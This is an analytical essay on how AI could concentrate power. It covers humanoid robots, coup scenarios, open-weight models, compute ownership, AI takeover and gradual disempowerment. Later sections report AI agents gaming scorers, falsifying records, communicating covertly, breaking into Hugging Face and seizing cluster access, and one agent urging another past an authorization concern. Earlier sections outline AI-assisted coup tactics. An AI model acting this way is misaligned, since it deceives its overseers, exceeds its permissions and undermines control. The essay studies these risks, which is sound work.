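Robots are still far from running a factory on their own. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with fingered hands, controlled by the Gemini Robotics 2 model, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. Robot arms with simple grippers succeeded 74% to 90% of the time on tasks such as sorting tools and inserting parts. Factories may not need good robot hands, because engineers can redesign the work to suit grippers. But even with 90% success at each step, a robot would finish a ten-step job only about one time in three if nobody corrected its mistakes.

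General-purpose language models can control robots too, with help. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, now tests them on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise software already trained to control its movements.

Humanoid robots are getting cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar put their 2025 price at $30,000 to $150,000. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. A $30,000 robot that replaced one worker at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The estimated doubling time is much longer because doubling an economy also takes new factories and power stations.

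Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are making. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Chinese makers accounted for over 97% of shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

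Only 13% of these robots, or roughly 2,900, went to manufacturing in the first half of 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data.

Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. Shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, and they would have to keep quadrupling every year for more than four years to reach 20 million a year. That is possible, but current growth depends heavily on sales to shows and laboratories, which will not buy millions of robots.

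Industrial robots, mostly arms that repeat set movements, are a better guide to who has factories ready to automate further. The table gives figures from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
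| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the world total. The federation expects worldwide robot installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, about 7% a year. The forecast extends current trends and does not assume AGI, but there is no sign in its figures that an industrial explosion has begun.

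### Whom the gate favours

The country with the most factories has a head start. China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, and Chinese companies supplied 55% of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China's five-year plan to 2030 also directs AI research towards physical uses. Forethought's podcast episode with Davidson and MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance.

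A follower that doubles its capacity every year would need a little over three years to close a ninefold gap if the leader stood still, and much longer if the leader was growing too. An American lead of a few months in AI would not make up for that unless the AI was also much better at designing machines. However, the United States could use factories in allied countries, whose economies combined with its own are larger than China's.

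Existing factory owners would gain as well. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. The Germans might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed to provide this service, but a single seller could charge monopoly prices. Either way, the new robots would be in Germany, which would spread physical power across many owners and governments. Someone trying to concentrate power would have to prevent such trade or buy the factories.

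A developer that tried to build its own industry would start far behind. Davidson compares a hypothetical company with $1 trillion of productive physical capital to the world's total of about $400 trillion. The company might have nine months to overtake everyone else before rivals caught up in AI, so its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. At one doubling a year, this would take nine years. Davidson bet against such rapid growth when he wrote the article, but later added that it is more plausible if the AI has already improved itself far beyond human level.

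The company would also need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might try to secure by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to keep the government from breaking it up while the factories grew.

A company needs far less industry to threaten its own government than to outgrow the rest of the world. In the drone-army scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the chief executive only has to switch existing factories and robots to making weapons. In the past, raising a private army took many people and a long time, and others would have noticed. Officials have little reason to object to general-purpose factories beforehand, and if the factories have no workers, nobody there can report the change.

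But the factories would be impossible to hide, and a worried government could restrict their electricity, inspect them or buy the same robots for its own forces. The danger is greatest if a company can switch its factories to making weapons within weeks while the government takes months to make a decision.

### Taking a government without robots

Past coups succeeded with human soldiers, so capturing a state does not require a robot army. Davidson and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases in which AI helps without controlling any weapons. In one, a head of state brings all frontier AI development into a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help him win landslide elections and selectively prosecute opponents. He then has them carry out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to claim emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature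 without serious resistance.

In the other case, officers rely on one AI system for strategic advice because it is better than the alternatives. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that a coup already has broad support. If Singh is right that coups depend on what soldiers expect one another to do, this is a very efficient way to stage one. The plot would work less well if officers could compare several independent advisers.

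A lack of robots and factories does little to stop someone from seizing a state. It is a bigger obstacle to keeping one, because soldiers and workers who accepted the new ruler could later change their minds. Robots are not necessary for keeping power either, since the Kim family has ruled North Korea with human soldiers since the 1940s. But robots would let a ruler stay in power with much less support.

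### Seizing a state and dominating the world

A leader who had captured the United States or China could try to outgrow the rest of the world, which no company is likely to manage alone. Davidson's main doubt about this strategy is that a free country would keep selling its technology abroad, and its citizens would object to making everyone poorer to gain dominance. A small group that controlled the government through obedient AI could ignore those objections and ban the sales. A takeover at home would make world dominance more likely, and a head of state is better placed than a company leader to carry out both.

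The leader could also make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that did this would be very hard to catch. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, since other countries would see what was at stake.

Davidson's analysis leaves out war, which may be its biggest gap. Other countries would see the factories and power stations going up, and even in the fastest row of the table they would have more than three years before the leader produced half the world's output. A nuclear-armed state that expected to become powerless could use that time to threaten or destroy the factories.

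## Whether wider access to AI spreads the risk to more actors

Very few governments could produce half of the world's output, but a president who wants to be free of courts and elections only has to overpower opponents at home. If capable AI becomes cheap and easy to get, the leaders of dozens of mid-sized states might manage that, and so might heads of security agencies, private security firms and armed groups. The opposing view is that decisive capabilities will stay with the few who have the newest models and the most computing power.

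The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone trying to seize power needs AI that is good enough for the job or AI that is better than everyone else's.

### Old capabilities get cheaper while new ones cost more

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than 5-fold a year after two years.

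How fast AI prices fall depends a lot on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. One reader of the Epoch AI article noted that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price drop. Another argued that open-ended work also needs retries, checks and a human to approve the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly.

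The second objection matters more for a leader who wants to replace a ministry than for one who wants to spy on people, since a secret police force can tolerate many mistakes. On the earlier estimate, reading the messages of 10 million people would cost about $2,700 a day. Even at the slower rate of price decline for older capabilities, the cost would fall below $600 within a year. Most governments could already afford the higher figure, so cheaper AI matters most to smaller actors, such as a governing party, a provincial police chief or a private firm.

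According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate for three years, a state that could just afford a frontier training run today would need about 43 times the budget to afford one then.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that frontier developers' own models are getting cheaper too, so open models threaten their business less than they seem to. But a ruler may care less about price than about having a model that nobody can take away.

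### How far behind open-weight models are

An American developer can refuse a customer, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut off foreign users altogether. Neither can withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded its trained parameters can keep running it. Users can also easily get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A leader with such a model would not have to worry that the AI would refuse an illegal order on its developer's instructions.

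*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

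Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI put the average at four months between January and May 2026. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months for a slightly older model, down from six to ten. Public benchmarks can understate the lag because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

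As with the lead among top developers, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. If everyone moves twice as fast, a follower six months behind is behind by what used to be a year of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests this may already be happening.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about three. At four times the speed, it would be about nine.

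Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. There is little other sign that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, though AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk.

The lag could also grow if the leaders do research with their best private models while followers have to use weaker ones. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which a company that only publishes weights does not receive.

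### Who owns the computing power

A downloaded model still needs chips to run, and a few American companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the computing power added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

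Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, which gives those companies some leverage over them. This may change. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028, as 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to be so much more efficient that this half will provide more computing power than all older chips combined. This is one analyst's forecast, and it assumes the two companies can keep paying.

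Falling costs do not reduce this kind of inequality. If running a model becomes 13 times cheaper, a small state can run 13 times as many copies, but so can a company with a hundred times as many chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. If those agents were distributed as chips were at the end of 2025, about 1.4 billion would run on the five companies' hardware.

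More copies are not always useful, though. Once a police force can read every message in the country, a rival with a hundred times as many chips cannot read them any better. The computing power that a mid-sized state can afford is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, and 1.7 million, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, at the end of 2025. At the same ratio of power to computing capacity, matching OpenAI's 2023 capacity would take about 0.11 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a 0.11-gigawatt one might cost a little over $4 billion. Many governments could pay that, but they would have about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

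### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed people who follow foreign policy about how AI would change the distribution of power by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents used a slider that ran from 0 (two or three actors could build frontier AI) to 100 (dozens could). Concentration was expected by 46% and diffusion by 54%. They were sharply divided, with only 10% choosing a score between 40 and 60.

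In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the split probably reflects two views of how AI will develop. Some respondents expect larger models and more computing power to keep producing better AI, which would keep the frontier expensive. Others expect a breakthrough that makes frontier models smaller and cheaper.

The respondents were CFR's own members and members of foreign policy institutes linked to it, and Brandt and Segal do not present them as a representative sample. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of the oldest group. But giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall figure only to about 49%, so the respondents'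 ages do not explain the split.

The question was about who could build the best AI of 2035, so cheap copies of older models do not count as diffusion. The 54% were therefore predicting much more than a continued fall in prices. Their view is hard to reconcile with the figures on chips and training costs unless developers find a much cheaper way to build frontier models.

More than 60% of respondents thought that nationalising a leading developer would concentrate capability, which fits the argument that a merged state project would have no domestic rivals. More than 65% thought that openly releasing a model that matched the frontier would spread capability.

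In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, three-quarters of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. The questionnaire counts companies as nonstate actors, along with armed groups and criminal networks, and nearly 70% of respondents named frontier developers as most likely to gain the most. The result therefore supports the worry about company leaders more than the worry about AI spreading to more actors.

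### Which mid-tier actors gain, and when

The table lists the smaller actors that would probably gain from wider access at each stage. The entries are inferences from how each stage works, because nobody has yet seen the later stages.

| Stage | Who gains most from wider access | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers lead | Elected leaders who are already weakening courts and the press; armed groups that want to hack | Leaders still need soldiers and officials; armed groups still cannot govern |
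| States assert control | Heads of security agencies that run a country's AI | Leaders can dismiss them, and the best models may stay abroad |
| Armed forces and offices automate | Regional powers and private security firms | Imported chips and weapons |
| Industry automates | States with many factories or cheap energy | Much larger economies growing at the same time |

Elected leaders gain early because they already have legal authority, a police force and often a majority in parliament. They may be short of loyal people to watch opponents, find legal loopholes and do the work of officials who resign, but year-old AI could help with all of this. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip lagged the frontier by a year or less, so a leader would not need a large data centre to begin.

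A security chief has the best chance of concentrating power when the state takes charge of AI. In a mid-sized country, one agency might run the government's only powerful system, perhaps an open-weight model it had adapted without telling the developer. The agency's head would then control much of what the country's leader knew, as the director of a merged American project would.

Rich countries with few citizens, such as some of the Gulf states, can buy weapons now but can't easily raise a large army. If machines replaced soldiers, money could make up for a small population, and a ruler could threaten neighbours without asking many citizens to fight. The ruler would probably still depend on the United States or China for chips, and either could refuse to supply them.

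Private security firms could gain in the same stage, because a ruler who distrusted the army might hire one to protect the government. The firm could then turn on its client. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary company Wagner took over a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, but few Russian units joined the mutiny, and Wagner's leader called it off within about a day. A firm whose machines obeyed its owner would not have to worry about its own men deserting. It would still have to defeat or deter the army, which might be possible in a small country with a weak army.

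Armed groups could do a lot of damage with cheap AI, but that would not by itself concentrate power in their hands. A group that can shut down a power grid would still have to collect taxes, run courts and keep rivals away to control the country. The exception is a state so weak that the group already governs part of it.

By the time industry automates, most of these actors are likely to be falling behind. A country with 1% of world output that doubled its economy every year would take about seven years to reach half, even if everyone else grew by only 3% a year. Larger countries are unlikely to keep growing that slowly for seven years.

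### Many local power grabs or one global one

Wider access to AI could make national power grabs more common without making any of the new actors a contender for world dominance. To take over a country, a leader has to be stronger than the domestic opposition, the courts and perhaps the army, and year-old AI may be enough for that. It is very unlikely to be enough for world dominance, which would require being stronger than the countries with the best models, the most chips and the most factories.

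Suppose wider access gave the leaders of 50 mid-sized countries a 2% chance each of taking lasting control at home. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 64%, compared with the invented 4.32% for the head of state in the earlier table. Mid-sized states as a group would then rank first by the likelihood of carrying out an AI-enabled power grab in any country.

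Counting the people affected gives a different answer. If each of the 50 countries had 20 million people, the expected number living under such a ruler would be 20 million. A 1% chance of one actor dominating more than 8 billion people would put that number above 80 million. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who agree on the facts about diffusion may still disagree about whether it should change the ranking.

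A local power grab may also be easier to reverse than a global one. Stronger countries can impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or support the opposition, but they may equally keep a ruler in power who is useful to them. For citizens, a local takeover could last as long as global domination if the ruler no longer needed their work or obedience and no foreign government cared enough to act.

### Whether diffusion helps defenders as much

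People who favour wide access reply that everyone else gets the same tools. Journalists could use AI to search government contracts for corruption, opposition parties could match the ruling party's output, and a small country could defend itself with cheap drones. The persuasion experiments described earlier give this some support, since an advantage in volume shrinks once both sides have good AI.

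The reply is best tested in computer security. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. Without human help, the model worked out from the fixes how to attack six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The tests were offline, and the same approach did not work on Chrome. Still, an attack that used to require expertise or special access to frontier models is now within reach of almost anyone.

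Defenders can respond by getting fixes to users faster, and they can often use better AI than the attackers. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, software companies with access to those closed models have about that long to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. AISI warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. But a longer lag also gives a few developers and officials exclusive access to the best models for longer.

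A company can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to everyone, but a parliament that has lost its powers needs a majority, a willing court or an uprising to get them back. An opposition party might have the same AI model as the government but still lack the government's police records, legal powers and ability to make arrests. Wide access to AI would help the party most while judges still ruled against the government and officials still carried out their rulings. If a leader had already replaced those officials with obedient AI, the opposition could use its own AI to document every abuse but would have nowhere to take the evidence.

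## AI systems themselves as holders of power

Every actor ranked so far gains power because AI systems carry out that actor's wishes. If the systems had aims of their own, a leader could use them to seize power and then lose it to them. People might also lose control without a power grab, by handing decisions to AI systems until nobody could take them back.

AI systems could come to hold power through AI takeover or through gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual disempowerment as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and no single event that marks the loss of control.

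Neither route requires AI to be conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that a system may act to secure extra resources or its own continued operation because these can help it finish its task. The paper adds that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

### How an AI takeover might unfold

Developers train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a model can pass its tests and still have learned aims that nobody intended. Researchers call such a model misaligned.

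A takeover would probably begin inside a frontier developer, where the strongest models run first. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running without human knowledge or permission. Such a group might weaken the company's monitoring and influence the training of later models so that they shared its aims. As the company handed more work to AI, the group would gain influence over everything the company built, including systems for governments and armies. This scenario involves many steps, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one doesn't automatically support the rest.

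METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concludes that they plausibly had all three for small deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact non-public information or quietly withdraw from the exercise, so it was less demanding than a compulsory audit.

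The table shows how AI systems' dependence on people might change. Its entries are inferences about what future systems could do.

| Stage | What misaligned AI might do | What it would still need people for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers lead | Hide activity and influence later models | Electricity, chips, repairs and any use of force |
| States assert control | Mislead officials who rely on its advice | The same, plus officials to carry out decisions |
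| Armed forces and offices automate | Direct weapons and run ministries | Maintaining weapons, power stations and chip factories |
| Industry automates | Produce and repair what it runs on | Very little |

AI systems could make a decisive move in the first stage, but they are unlikely to top the ranking before the third. Until then, people who realised what was happening could cut off the electricity or refuse to do repairs. Needing people for physical work would only partly limit AI systems, because they could deceive or pay people to do it. The risk is highest in the fourth stage, when people could no longer stop AI systems by refusing to work.

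### How a human power grab could hand control to AI

Davidson sees AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as very similar threats. In both, AI systems hide their goals, pass them on to their successors and wait until powerful institutions depend on them. In a coup that relies on secretly loyal AI, a person chose the hidden goal, whereas in an AI takeover it arose by accident in training. An audit that could detect one kind of hidden goal might therefore also detect the other. Davidson considers the two risks comparable in importance but thinks coups are much more neglected.

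One reply to this comparison is that an AI-enabled coup could easily turn into an AI takeover. Someone using AI to seize a country has to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plot and so can't easily be used to watch the AI. A plotter who removes the human checks on their own power therefore also removes the checks on the AI.

If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that its developers had trained it well and that an AI takeover had never been very likely. But a misaligned AI might also hand over power if it found a human ruler useful for a while, perhaps because foreign governments would rather negotiate with a person. The ruler would then sign treaties and appoint ministers without knowing that the AI could depose the ruler at any time.

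Davidson and colleagues also think a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might succeed until the AI took power itself. They expect plotters to be less willing to use obviously misaligned AI. The danger therefore comes mostly from AI that seems obedient, which is also the kind companies and armies would be most willing to deploy.

Some people argue that a human takeover would at least reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because it would end the race that pushes developers to be careless. A human takeover might end the race within one country, but the new ruler could still compete recklessly with other countries.

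### Why the ranking depends on obedience

An AI that refuses an illegal order, or carries it out badly, weakens a human plotter without gaining power itself. AI would move up the ranking only if it disobeyed in pursuit of its own aims.

In the table of invented monthly chances, the overall chances of the company leader, the head of state and the commander add up to 9.72%. If the AI that did the work then kept the power in 10% of their successes, AI systems would have a 0.97% chance, well below the head of state's 3.89%. If the share were about 31%, AI systems and the head of state would tie at 3%, and above that AI systems would rank first without having started a takeover themselves. If AI also had a 2% chance of taking over without any human plotter, it would rank first if it kept power in more than about 17% of the human successes.

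The calculation leaves out distrust of the AI, which might deter some plotters and so make both people and AI less likely to take power. But plotters may be overconfident, and might decide they have to act before a rival does.

Better methods for making AI do what its controllers want would therefore make an AI takeover less likely, but they would also let a company leader or a president rely on AI to help with a power grab. Developers could reduce both risks by training AI to obey the law even when its controllers objected, provided the training worked. The size of each risk depends on whether AI systems do what people tell them, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence on this.

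### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, but had intended them to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI.

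About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents divided up the work and developed rules for vetoing or pausing one another's actions. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. METR thinks that, together, they reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

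The agents' motive was much narrower than their methods might suggest. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, because many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another.

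The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered telling a human. One cited the task being impossible and "peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

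That reasoning resembles that of soldiers in Singh's account of coups, who join because they expect others to. Machines that each obeyed one commander would not be open to this kind of influence. But OpenAI found that its agents picked up goals from one another. One agent hesitated because an action was unauthorised, until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. If military AI behaved like this, one compromised system might win over others, and a leader who had removed the human soldiers might not be able to stop it.

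Investigators also found deception by AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers cases from before July, lists 25 in which agents both overstepped their instructions and hid something. It lists none in which agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from logs. In July, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records. The cases METR noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases.

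Nothing in METR's account shows the agents trying to gain lasting control over anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and they often got in each other's way. OpenAI writes that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The closest they came to seeking power was when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group later. This fits the argument that resources help with almost any aim. The early stages of a takeover might also look like this, but it doesn't show that these agents would have gone further.

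METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It covered events only up to 13 July, six days before OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. The three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

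Other published cases suggest that the July attack was extreme but not unique. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead obtained the original and submitted a copy. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. Anthropic has disclosed that its models also escaped from a test environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The two companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible.

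Testing agents one at a time might not predict how they will behave as a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents that are safe individually often do not form a safe group, and that misaligned behaviour might appear in many copies at once. A thousand copies of one model may all respond to a situation in the same way, whereas a human conspiracy has to recruit people with different interests.

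Future investigators may also struggle to learn why a group of agents acted as it did, even if they can establish what it did. Most of what investigators know about the agents' reasons comes from the text a model writes while working through a problem. Fortune reported that OpenAI found this text revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

### Losing control to AI that obeys

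Even perfectly obedient AI could leave people without control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People visibly influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems' need for human work and thought may matter more. As AI takes over that work, people could lose this influence even if no AI system tries to gain power.

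Businesses produce what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, and most of them have it because someone needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues note that US consumer spending is about 70% of the country's output, and that pay for work stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, more money would go to the owners of AI, or be spent by AI systems on companies' behalf, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

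People might not notice the shift in power to AI systems until it was too late. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Employers and students might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, leaving fewer people able to take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. Beliefs and customs used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much harm it did. They could also produce and test persuasive ideas much faster than societies learn to resist them.

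An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People shared its conversations widely, the conversations entered later models' training data, and other companies' models slipped easily into the same personality.

The state would no longer depend on people's taxes and labour, or on soldiers who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Elections would continue, but voters might need AI to understand the rules they lived under, and officials might be unable to explain a decision because an AI had made it.

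Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would rely on the government for income, and the government would no longer depend on them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they could read.

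Competition makes it hard to stop handing work to AI systems. A bank that insists on human approval for every loan loses customers to one that answers in seconds. A government that keeps human analysts worries that a rival's AI will act first. The people who hand over more work may each be acting sensibly, even if most of them would prefer that nobody did. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the resulting loss of human power.

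Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit easily into a ranking of power concentrators, since no small group has to gain control. It may mainly make the human positions in the ranking less meaningful. The fictional council in the Apex scenario depended on Apex's executives for information. If the executives stopped understanding their systems' advice, they could be just as dependent on those systems.

The argument is weakest on whether the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions may still have the right to take them back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis but keeps training doctors has only delegated the task, whereas a country that closes its medical schools may lose the ability to diagnose patients without AI.

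Another weakness of gradual scenarios, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, political upheaval or a financial crisis, any of which might stop companies from building more data centres. Human influence could then recover. But this protection would be much weaker once factories and armies ran themselves, because AI would then depend less on the society it was disrupting.

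A single ruler with obedient AI could also escape the competitive pressure, at least at home, by ordering everyone to slow down. Extreme power concentration might therefore protect the ruler from one kind of disempowerment while leaving everyone else completely disempowered.

### Is the responsible actor always human?

Some sceptics think AI systems don't belong in the ranking, because they are instruments and a person is always responsible for what they do. The July attack gives this view some support, since OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards, set impossible tasks and let the agents connect through a shared system. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who responded to a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

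According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the argument that the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's "profound negligence" misses the point, although negligence did help make the attack possible. The blog cites Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who was surprised that AI had begun to coordinate like this so early in its development.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the instrument view more broadly. They argue that laws written for products, infrastructure or online platforms do not account for how some AI systems now shape information and make important decisions with little human involvement. They want policymakers to treat these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They claim only that AI now does some of what powerful institutions do, not that it is conscious or a person.

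Much of this disagreement comes from treating responsibility and control as the same thing. A company that lets toxic gas escape is responsible for the harm, even though nobody can control the gas once it is in the air. Similarly, AI systems might hold power that no one could take back, even if a court rightly blamed the people who built them. A ranking of who holds power should depend on whether anyone can still stop or correct the systems.

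By that standard, AI systems were not independent holders of power at the end of 2026. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs six days later. The view of AI systems as instruments describes the present fairly well, although the agents had been communicating without permission since May. It would become inaccurate if AI systems could keep running after the people responsible decided to shut them down.

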